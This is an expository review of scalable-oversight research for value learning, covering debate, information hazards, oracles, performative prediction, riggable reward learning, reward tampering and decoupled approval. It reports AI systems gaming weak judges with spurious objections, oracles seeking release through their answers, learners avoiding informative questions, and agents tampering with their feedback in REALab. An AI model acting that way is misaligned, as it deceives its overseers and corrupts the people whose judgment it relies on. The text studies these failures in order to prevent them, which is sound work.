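Smaller experiments have given partly similar results. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, picked the best of up to 20 solutions to ten coding problems. Selecting by the judge's approval alone made the solutions less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, solutions to mathematics problems improved during training, but a weak judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and wrong in its last, when the solver could no longer answer. Possible fixes are simultaneous final statements and a penalty for spurious objections.

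Developers of a mathematics solver can tolerate this to some extent, because they can discard the debates after training and keep the improved solver. In Kosoy's proposal, however, the woman reads each debate herself, so a critic that learned to win with fabricated quotations would mislead her directly, even if training had also made the annotations more faithful.

When debaters are unequal, persuasive skill is also an advantage regardless of the truth. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) pitted their system against cases written by people. An AI judge gave it the win in 8 of 10 simulated rounds when it supported a policy and 9 of 10 when it opposed one. The questions had no known right answer, so this shows only that the stronger side can win from either position. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games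 in which debate did best for a given skill gap, but every game became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

There is some evidence that honesty gives debaters an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. However, the experiment could not measure whether the judges became more accurate, and a model's beliefs may be wrong.

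### Random error

Judges can fail in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another. Random errors are the easiest to correct, because independent judges rarely all make the same one. If each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with 3 judges, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101.

Hilton and Irving describe the judge similarly in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In their model, a debate eventually reaches questions that people answer directly, and each answer is a random draw from the answers people might give. Asking often enough can correct for the noise, but asking the same person again works less well because she remembers her last answer.

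In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, small groups of people who voted after a debate reached 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight. Accuracy was below 50% before the debate in both cases. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate because it made them conform. When panels of three copies of one model had to agree, and two of the three had begun with the correct general belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion.

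### Systematic bias

A systematic bias makes many judges err in the same direction, which a debater can learn to predict. Suppose nearly all judges get the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong. A majority vote of 101 judges is then still right only 60% of the time. Training can make this worse by moving the debate towards the questions that people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same point about AI-written research, where the mistakes that remain after optimization tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

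Additional judges help if their biases differ. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered that of seven copies of one model. In panels of copies, a judge who alone had the correct answer gave it up more often than one who alone had a wrong answer, while the reverse was true in varied panels. The varied judges also had different demographic descriptions, so the benefit may not come from using different models. A panel for annotations might similarly combine people and models that are unlikely to be misled by the same wording.

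Designers can change the rules of a debate to counter a bias they know about. A word limit counters a preference for long answers, and simultaneous turns counter a preference for the last speaker. Unknown biases are harder to handle. Hilton and Irving propose debate protocols that still work when people make systematic errors, as long as not too many of those errors are in unknown places.

For example, suppose a conclusion can draw on 1,000 small questions and people are systematically wrong about 10 of them. If the judge picks 25 at random and goes by the majority, one or two bad questions will almost never change the result. But if the debaters choose a single question to decide the debate, a dishonest one will steer towards one of those 10. The conclusion must therefore depend on many answers, which also protects against obfuscated arguments.

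Chen and colleagues, who proposed adding random noise to help debaters learn, tested the idea on 100 reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. After each round, the judge gave the probability that each side was right. The researchers added random errors of about 20 percentage points to the probabilities the debaters saw, made the debaters' word choice more random, or did both. All three versions raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination's improvement was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This is weak evidence, because testing three versions makes it more likely that one would appear significant by chance.

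Such noise doesn't correct the judge's bias and can hide that bias from the debaters only for a while. Suppose a phrase raises the judge's probability by 5 points. A typical error of 20 points would hide this effect in a single debate, but over 400 debates the typical error in the average falls to 1 point, so a debater in training would probably discover the phrase.

### Corruption

Corruption differs from bias in that the debate itself changes the judge, so each additional debate adds risk. If each debate has a 1% chance of corrupting the judge, and she judges 20 debates to check one annotation, the total risk is about 18%.

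Twenty judges who read the same debate separately would probably reach a sound majority verdict, as long as a statement that corrupts one of them leaves most of the others unaffected. A statement that corrupts nearly everyone would defeat the panel. A panel can decide whether an annotation is faithful, so the woman might not have to read the debate, but only she can say how much she would pay to avoid a fire. Adding noise to the debaters' feedback doesn't protect her either, because a corrupting statement affects her whether or not the debater learns that it worked.

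### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarize it, debate training helps to make a system honest, but the argument requires debate to supply a trustworthy reward. It also depends on assumptions about whether training converges, whether the system explores enough, and whether obfuscated arguments can win. *Can we trust the judge* reports that the sketch suggests improving exploration by training one debater while the other stays fixed, so that the first learns to expose flaws a human judge might miss.

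The mathematics experiment gives some support to the assumption about reward, since the judge's verdicts stayed reliable through long training. But it needed a word limit chosen by trial and error, and the researchers needed the correct answers to tell whether the limit worked. Hilton and Irving note that the safety case sketch treats systematic human error as a weak point. Corruption is a further problem because a corrupted judge's rewards can look entirely consistent.

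### Debaters rewarded for corrupting a person

None of these experiments tested debaters that could corrupt a human judge and were rewarded for it. The recent experiments with human judges used models that were instructed to argue but not trained against those judges. The experiments that trained debaters with reinforcement learning used fixed AI judges. A fixed judge starts each debate in the same state, so these experiments can reveal its biases but not lasting changes to its judgment.

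These experiments also measured the wrong outcome for value learning. Researchers counted correct verdicts about facts, but a value learner depends on the answers its user gives after the verdict. None of them checked whether a debate had changed what the judges wanted. Carro and colleagues came closest by asking some participants about a related question instead of the one debated, though these questions were still factual. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

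A direct test would be hard to justify, because researchers would have to reward a system for damaging people's judgment. They could instead test influence over a trivial preference, such as a choice between two paint colours. The debate would be about whether a description of the paint was accurate, but one debater would earn extra reward if the participant later chose a particular colour. Researchers could then compare the choices of participants who saw an opponent's replies with the choices of those who didn't. This would show whether the opponent can prevent this kind of influence or only correct false statements.

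## Withholding information that could corrupt the user

Debate can expose a misleading explanation, but it offers little help in Kosoy's scenario, where a user asks about a possible future and the truthful, detailed answer corrupts her. For example, the woman renovating her house might ask what her evenings would be like in ten years if she installed a fully automated living room. A faithful answer might describe an entertainment so absorbing that she then judges every plan by how soon she could have it. This is corruption without manipulation, because nobody lied to her and nothing rewarded the system for changing her.

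Kosoy suggests either limiting the user to small amounts of information or building the system to detect the danger itself. The system would then refuse to answer, or give a censored answer and tell the user that it left out something potentially harmful.

### Harm to the reader and harm to others

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A chatbot that refuses to give the genetic sequence of a deadly virus is preventing misuse, since a reader could use the sequence to harm other people but her own judgment is not at risk. A value learner also has to guard against harm to the reader, because her judgment is its source of evidence. The virus sequence is dangerous in the hands of any capable and malicious reader, whereas a vivid description of a fine wine may harm a recovering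 alcoholic and nobody else. A filter against corruption therefore has to take the individual reader into account.

Several of Bostrom's types could affect the renovation interview:

| Hazard | How true information does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evocation | A vivid presentation causes a reaction that a dry one would not | A photograph of a burnt nursery beside correct fire statistics |
| Temptation | It weakens a person's resolve | A description of a marble bathroom when she is trying to save money |
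| Biasing | It triggers or strengthens a bias | The price of a neighbour's luxury kitchen, just before she says what she would pay for hers |
| Ideological | It combines with a false belief | News that a designer she trusts blindly advises against smoke alarms |
| Mindset | It changes her general outlook | Hundreds of true stories about dishonest builders |

Rewriting an answer in dry prose can remove an evocation hazard without deleting facts. The other hazards come mostly from the content or the amount of it, so removing them usually means leaving information out.

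### A narrow channel

Suppose a trusted source writes $2^k$ possible replies, and the system can only choose which one the woman reads. Its choice carries $k$ bits of information. If each draft has a probability of ε of corrupting her, then

$$\Pr(\text{the chosen reply corrupts her}) \le 2^k\varepsilon.$$

This is the best-of-$n$ bound with $n = 2^k$, so it holds however the system chooses.

The table assumes that one draft in a million is corrupting and that the drafts are independent. It compares an easy question, which one draft in 100 answers well, with a hard one, which one draft in 100,000 answers well.

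| $k$ | Drafts | Chance of a good answer to the easy question | Chance of a good answer to the hard question | Chance that some draft is corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8% | 0.008% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 1,024 | Over 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 65% |

At $k = 20$, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. Ten bits are enough for the easy question, for example one about choosing bathroom tiles. A detailed prediction is much harder, because the trusted source doesn't know the future. If a description contains 20 independent details, each with an even chance of being right, only about one draft in a million gets them all right, so accuracy alone requires about 20 bits.

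Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a stricter version for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns the most reward by escaping, and that at least one possible message would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the designers know or strongly believe to be safe. The list might contain just "yes" and "no", or the names of companies whose shares could rise.

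Answers that are safe individually can combine into a dangerous message. In one example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, designers trust any 5-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the oracles could get more reward by jointly delivering a message that gets them released. A single oracle could do the same over several questions, so its reward must depend only on the current question.

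Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest that people could judge subtle answers after seeing the results. In value learning, this would reintroduce the original problem, because the oracle would again earn reward from the approval of someone who had read its answer.

### People who see only small questions

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* applies a similar limit to the people who supervise an AI system. The proposal splits a large question into small ones, and each person sees only a small piece. It defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. Showing the same clever argument to ten copies of that person would just corrupt all ten. Christiano hopes that questions too simple to split further are also too simple to contain an attack.

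Christiano measures an attack's complexity by how many random questions you would expect to draw from a harmless source before finding it. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million such questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts these numbers into about 10 and 38 words of typical English, or roughly 2.6 bits per word. At that rate, the 294-word messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments carried nearly 800 bits each.

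A test equivalent to 100 million independent random questions may be feasible. Christiano estimates that ten people could write 2 million questions in a year, and that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If such a test found no attack, the designers could be 95% confident that ε was below about 3 in 100 million. For a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, they could then allow about 15 bits, or six words of English. But Christiano is considering a thoughtful researcher who is aware of the known dangers, so the result might not apply to a homeowner going through a stressful renovation.

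This protection takes away some of the supervisor's abilities. If no translator may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and once the pieces are small enough, the best advice available may be to consult a dictionary. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that, with a limited set of inputs, designers could record a person's response to each one and replace her with a lookup table. The supervisor can no longer use knowledge that depends on seeing the whole. This could be a serious loss for value learning, because the woman may need to picture a whole day in the house to know whether she would like living there.

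### Predicting the hazard

The alternative is to allow long answers and have the system predict which ones are dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version. The predictor estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, given its data and its prior (the probabilities it starts with). Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it abstains. If answering raises the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a threshold $\alpha$, the system outputs "noprediction" instead.

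Suppose the woman's risk of becoming corrupted is 1 in 10,000 if the system abstains and 1 in 1,000 if it answers. Answering raises the odds by a factor of 10, which is 2.3 on the logarithmic scale, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 1$ withholds the answer. If her risk is already 50%, the same guardrail allows an answer that raises it to 73%. Designers might therefore also need an absolute limit for corruption, since the users at highest risk would otherwise get the least protection.

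A guardrail can predict that information will corrupt the user only if its prior gives that outcome some probability. In Kosoy's design, the system's world model includes its conversation with the user and the processes that could make her answers unreliable. The prior must distinguish what she values from what she says, and include ways that reading something could make her answers stop reflecting her values. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that her approval alone can't show which descriptions corrupted her.

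The system could learn about many hazards without causing them. It could study harm already done to others, such as the copycat suicides that researchers have linked to press reports of well-known cases. It could ask the woman in advance which subjects she wants to avoid, naming only broad categories. If some information affects her by accident and the effect fades, the system could also learn from that by asking her again later. But there is no record of a temptation that nobody has encountered, and a detailed description of the future could contain one.

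The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, not harm from honest mistakes due to missing data. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, but their argument relies on a process that separates facts from claims in the training data. They give requirements for this process but no complete algorithm.

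When hazards are rare, even a good filter withholds many more harmless replies than hazardous ones. Suppose one reply in a million is hazardous, and the filter withholds 99% of hazardous replies and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million replies, it withholds about 10,000 harmless ones and probably the single hazardous one. The chance that a reply is hazardous and gets through is then about 1 in 100 million. If designers filter all the drafts before the system chooses among them, this lower ε allows the channel to carry about 6.6 more bits at the same risk.

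### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can give long answers but earns nothing by influencing its readers. For a small, random share of questions, the designers hide the answer from everyone (an "erasure"). An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. For all other questions, the designers shut the oracle down with no reward before anyone reads the answer.

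Let $I_E$ be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ the quantity to predict, and $o$ the oracle's answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to an honest prediction as long as the prediction can't affect the outcome. The best answer is then $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody reads the prediction. Frightening the woman earns the oracle nothing, because it can earn a reward only if she never sees the answer.

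The automatic system must be able to measure the outcome. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. People also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the oracle's safety depends on how the trained model represents the world in which nobody reads its answer.

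The design removes the oracle's incentive to steer the woman, but a true answer can still corrupt her. If an accurate account of the next ten years includes something that would ruin her judgment, the oracle gets the most reward by including it. Selection no longer makes such content more likely, but the relevant ε is now the share of accurate answers that would corrupt her, and nobody has chosen those answers for safety. The risk is greatest if she asks for a future text, such as next year's most popular article on home design. Its author, in the worst case a hostile AI system, may have written it to be as persuasive as possible.

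Both of these oracle designs also limit conversation. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, acknowledges that users can't hold long discussions to clarify terms. This is a serious problem for Kosoy's proposal, because the system and its user must gradually build a shared language.

### Predictions that make themselves true

People may act on a counterfactual oracle's answer and so make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In one of their examples, a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. If a prediction was published, the company would earn 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a correct counterfactual prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. In training, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for published ones.

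Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since the person reading it knows that someone has read it. This is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A warning about a fire, for example, is most useful if it leads the woman to replace the wiring.

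Designers could instead ask for a prediction that stays correct after people read it. For the company above, this would be 10.5, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a prediction a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. They show that ordinary proper scoring rules generally don't reward fixed points.

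In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table applies their formula with the quadratic score, a standard proper scoring rule.

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected score |
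|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The system earns the highest score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement is inaccurate, but it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that special scoring rules can bring the best prediction as close as desired to a fixed point if there are only two outcomes and the prediction's influence is bounded. These rules are impractical because they make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

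A developer can avoid this incentive by repeatedly publishing a prediction and updating it as if the observed outcomes were fixed. In the bank example, the prediction settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The system no longer chooses an outcome to improve its score, but an arbitrary first prediction can still determine whether a bank run is likely.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI may be able to choose among self-fulfilling predictions. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a range of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. Under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability without any prediction to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there. If the bank has a 30% chance of a run without a prediction, the system reports 10% to 30%. The system no longer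 has a choice, but its answer still influences people, and Heitzig considers that influence the purpose of asking. A variant that includes every fixed point would cover at least 10% to 90%, which would tell depositors very little.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a particular problem for value learning because they can be about the user's values. Suppose the woman asks whether she will be glad in ten years that she replaced the old staircase. If the assistant predicts she will be, she may replace it and grow used to the new one. If it predicts regret, she may keep the old staircase and grow fonder of it. Either prediction could come true, so the assistant can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

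The assistant could instead predict how she would feel after each choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that a prediction influences the world through the reader's reaction, so making the prediction conditional on that reaction removes its effect on the outcome. The predictor could still misreport some predictions to influence which action she takes. The proposed remedy is to have predictors compete in a zero-sum game, as debaters do.

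### Omissions and warnings

A system that can withhold information can mislead the woman without telling her anything false. It might do so by accident. For instance, if accounts of house fires are more vivid than accounts of financial hardship, the filter might remove more of the fire accounts, and she would see too little of the case for sprinklers. If the system tells her that something is missing, she can allow for this, as she can with selective evidence in a debate, but only if she has some idea of what the filter tends to remove.

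Designers can also make sure the system gains nothing by withholding information. Bengio and colleagues aim for this by never using the effects of a released prediction as a training signal. This removes an incentive for biased omissions, but omissions could still be biased by accident.

A refusal can also reveal the answer. If the assistant usually tells the woman whether a contractor is likely to go bankrupt but refuses when the news is bad, she will soon learn what a refusal means. To prevent this, it would have to refuse whenever a question could have a hazardous answer, even if the true answer is harmless. Refusals also use some of a narrow channel's capacity, because 20 separate decisions to answer or refuse can carry 20 bits.

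Warnings can make people curious. Bostrom observes that secrets are alluring, and that the dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A user who learns that her assistant has withheld a description of a future entertainment might ask about it elsewhere. Withholding it silently would avoid this, but Bostrom suggests that concealment may erode trust, and the user couldn't correct for an omission she didn't know about.

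A vague warning is probably the better compromise. With the filter described earlier, only about one withheld reply in 10,000 is hazardous, so the assistant could truthfully tell the user that the missing passage is almost certainly harmless, which should make it less intriguing. The assistant could also offer a plain summary that answers her practical question.

### Persuasion and corruption

A censor has to decide which changes of mind count as corruption. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) reviews four possible criteria for manipulation: whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, intends to do so, hides its influence, or causes harm. Incentive and intent don't help in Kosoy's scenario, which can occur without either.

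Hidden influence is a more useful sign. A person who knows that someone is trying to persuade her can resist or ask for the other side, so the assistant could explain how a passage tends to affect readers before showing it. But Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed them may lead them to answer yes, which makes their reports unreliable. Openness may not be enough either, since Bostrom notes that people can absorb the habits of a bad role model even when they know it is bad and don't want to be influenced.

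The censor needs a baseline to judge whether a change in a person is harmful. Using the person's current state as the baseline, and treating every significant change from it as harmful, would forbid ordinary learning. People also change without an AI system. Carroll and colleagues describe a better baseline, which is an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. If the woman would have grown tired of the old staircase anyway, her new opinion isn't evidence that the system corrupted her.

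But this baseline favours whatever views a person's surroundings would have given her. If someone in a slaveholding society would never otherwise have met an argument for abolition, reading one would count as corruption by this standard. Bostrom makes the general point that no simple, widely accepted procedure separates good ideologies from bad ones, and that radical ideas may be most appropriate when existing conditions are very bad. A filter that blocked every large change of mind would therefore sometimes block the most valuable information.

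The woman could set some of the rules herself while her judgment is sound. Bostrom compares such precautions to having yourself tied to the mast before an experience that makes you more open to dangerous impulses. She might ask not to see pictures of accidents before answering questions about safety, but still want to read any argument that challenges her plans. The assistant could record her answers before she reads a doubtful passage, and present the passage in plain prose. If she then reversed an answer, the assistant could treat the change as uncertain until she has had time to reflect. The recorded answers would preserve some evidence of her earlier values even if the passage corrupted her. Her rules would still cover only dangers she could imagine in advance, and she might use them to shut out arguments she needs to hear.

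## Removing the incentive to manipulate

A filter or a limit on optimization makes manipulation less likely to succeed, but the system can still gain from it. Designers can instead set up learning so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's feedback. The counterfactual oracle does this by getting a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A value learner needs a different method because it has to talk to its user and learn from her replies.

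### Learning that the system can steer

Suppose the assistant must find out whether the woman wants to replace her old staircase or restore it. Replacing it is easy and would earn 10 points if that is her goal. Restoring it is slow and difficult and would earn only 1. The assistant knows that she will choose restoration if it asks plainly, and replacement if it first shows her a photograph of someone injured on old stairs. The photograph upsets her, which subtracts 1 point from the assistant's score under either goal.

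| Question | Score if the goal is replacement | Score if the goal is restoration | Goal the assistant learns | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 1 | Restoration | 1 |
| With the photograph | 9 | 0 | Replacement | 9 |

The assistant shows the photograph even though doing so is worse under both goals, because the assistant's score depends on which goal it ends up learning. The numbers come from an example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), in which a child asks a parent which career to pursue. The child asks the mother because she will recommend banking, which pays better than medicine, even though asking her lowers the score by a point whichever career is right.

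Armstrong and colleagues study systems that learn a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, while already acting on it. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. Let $\xi$ be the system's prior over possible worlds. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the system expects to learn,

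$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and after any partial history. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the system can push its learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which world $\mu$ the system is in. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each world, such that

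$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

The system's actions can then reveal the right reward function but can't change it.

These properties depend on what the system believes about its user. If the assistant is sure that the woman would give the same answer to both versions of the question, but doesn't know which answer, its learning is uninfluenceable. If her two answers are like independent coin tosses, its learning is unriggable but influenceable, because its choice of question can change her answer but it can't predict in which direction. In the table, it knows that the photograph will change her answer to replacement, so its learning is riggable.

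An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its side loses. Whether or not it does, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win and a 50% chance that it will be for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

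Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, though the uninfluenceable one's reward functions may be odd mixtures that nobody intended. The best policy under an unriggable process is never certain to earn less than some other policy under every reward function, as the assistant's was with the photograph. Every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

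A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In a small simulated version of the career example, both parents would have recommended medicine. The learner avoided asking them because, while it was unsure, it could count the banker's money at half its value. It scored 4.9 points by its own estimate, but −0.1 under the right reward function. An uninfluenceable learner scored 0.9. An assistant with this fault would stop asking the woman questions whenever it expected an answer that would lower its estimated score.

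The researchers also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the process would have learned under that policy. For instance, a system that must maximize the reward someone will write on a note in an hour can write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it must instead maximize the reward that the person would have written had the system never been switched on.

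In the staircase example, the default could be to ask the plain question. The woman's answer after seeing the photograph would then be only weak evidence of what she would have said without it. But the assistant has to estimate an answer she may never have given, and the designers have to choose a default that doesn't itself mislead her. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while running it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

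### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

Feedback tampering earlier meant lasting changes to a person, but here it means any influence over how a reward function is trained or updated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to find incentives to tamper. In the staircase example, arrows run from the assistant's question to the woman's answer, then to the learned reward function, and then to the assistant's reward.

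A system can get more reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from one of the system's decisions to its reward. The woman's answer lies on such a path, so the assistant may have an incentive to change it. If designers remove every such path, the assistant has no incentive to change her answer, however capable it becomes. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

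A further rule is that if the woman's answer affects the reward only through the assistant's own later actions, the assistant's only reason to influence her answer is to make it more informative. Designers want this kind of influence. The assistant would ask a clear question rather than a confusing one, but it would gain nothing by frightening her.

The research on this problem includes three remedies, which change the diagram in different places:

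- **Current reward-function optimization:** the system scores its plans by its current reward function, as in the remedy for wireheading described earlier. However, if it expects to act on an updated function later, it may try to prevent the update, and Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too.
- **Uninfluenceable reward modelling:** the reward depends on a fixed fact about what the user values, and her answers are only evidence of it. The system needs a model of how her answers relate to her values, including how a frightening photograph distorts them.
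- **Counterfactual reward modelling:** the reward depends on the feedback that the user would have given if the system had followed a default policy, as in the envelope example.

Armstrong and colleagues note that the last two meet their definition of uninfluenceable. The no-free-lunch theorem described earlier still applies to both. The causal analysis also covers only the objective that designers give the system, and Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a system with some other goal.

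### Decoupled approval

Another method needs no model of the user's values. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change which action a rating applies to. In ordinary training, the system acts, the user rates that action, and a corrupting action can raise its own rating. In decoupled approval, each step goes as follows:

1. The system draws an action from its policy.
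2. It draws another action, called the query, from the same policy, independently of the first.
3. It carries out the first action, and the user rates how good the query would be in that situation.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating. The action that the system carried out gets no credit.

If the assistant shows the woman a frightening photograph, the rating she inflates is usually for some other action, because the next query is no more likely to be about showing the photograph than about any other action.

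The guarantee depends on an assumption about corruption. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the user's true approval of query $k$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation after the system acts. Uesato and colleagues assume that the observed rating is

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}.$$

The offset $c_{s'}$ may depend on what the system has done, but must be the same for every query. Training changes the policy in proportion to $\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Because the system draws the action and the query independently, the average contribution of the offset is

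$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=0.$$

The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so a policy can't make every action more likely at once. On average, the system therefore learns as if there were no corruption.

Suppose the assistant chooses a plain description half the time and a frightening photograph the other half. The description deserves a rating of 6 and the photograph a 2. The table shows the average rating each receives as a query under decoupled approval.

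| Effect of the photograph on her next rating | Average for the description | Average for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| Adds 10 to any rating | 11 | 7 |
| Makes her give 12 to anything | 9 | 7 |
| Adds 10 only if she is rating the photograph | 6 | 7 |

Ordinary training would compare a 6 for the description with a 12 for the photograph in each of the last three rows, so it would favour the photograph. Decoupled approval preserves the true difference of 4 points in the second row. In the third, where the assumption fails, the difference shrinks but still favours the description, and in the last row it favours the photograph.

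The last row matters most for persuasive answers. A persuasive argument for replacing the staircase makes the woman approve of replacing it, and perhaps of the argument itself, rather than making her more generous towards everything. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They acknowledge that these actions violate the assumption, which they consider too strong for many real settings.

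They suggest that the method may still work if the policy rarely chooses such actions. If the assistant shows the photograph with probability $p$, the photograph's average rating in the last row is $2+10p$, which exceeds 6 only if $p$ is above 40%. Training therefore makes the photograph more common if the untrained assistant shows it more than 40% of the time, and rarer if it shows it less often than that. A stronger persuasive effect lowers this threshold. If the photograph added 1,000 points to its own rating, the threshold would be 0.4%.

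The method is also harder for the user, who has to judge actions without seeing their results. Her ratings have to account for each action's long-term consequences, because the system doesn't plan beyond the rating. A simpler design would have her rate every action before the system carries it out, but Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical. Even with that design, a persuasive description of an action could influence her.

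### The REALab experiments

Most simulated environments can't be used to test for tampering, because the agent has no way to alter its feedback. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world in which feedback reaches the agent through movable blocks. The distance between two blocks stores the current rating, so the agent can change the rating by pushing or throwing a block. The blocks represent the people who provide feedback, and moving them represents corrupting those people.

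Uesato and colleagues trained agents in this world to gather small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to a large one worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent received ever differed from the true rating by more than 10 points.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward stored in blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
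| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent walked straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents trained on approval optimized one action at a time, so they gathered apples as intended but moved a block when they happened to pass one. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. In the Q-learning versions of the two approval agents, it lowered the rate from 26% to 12%.

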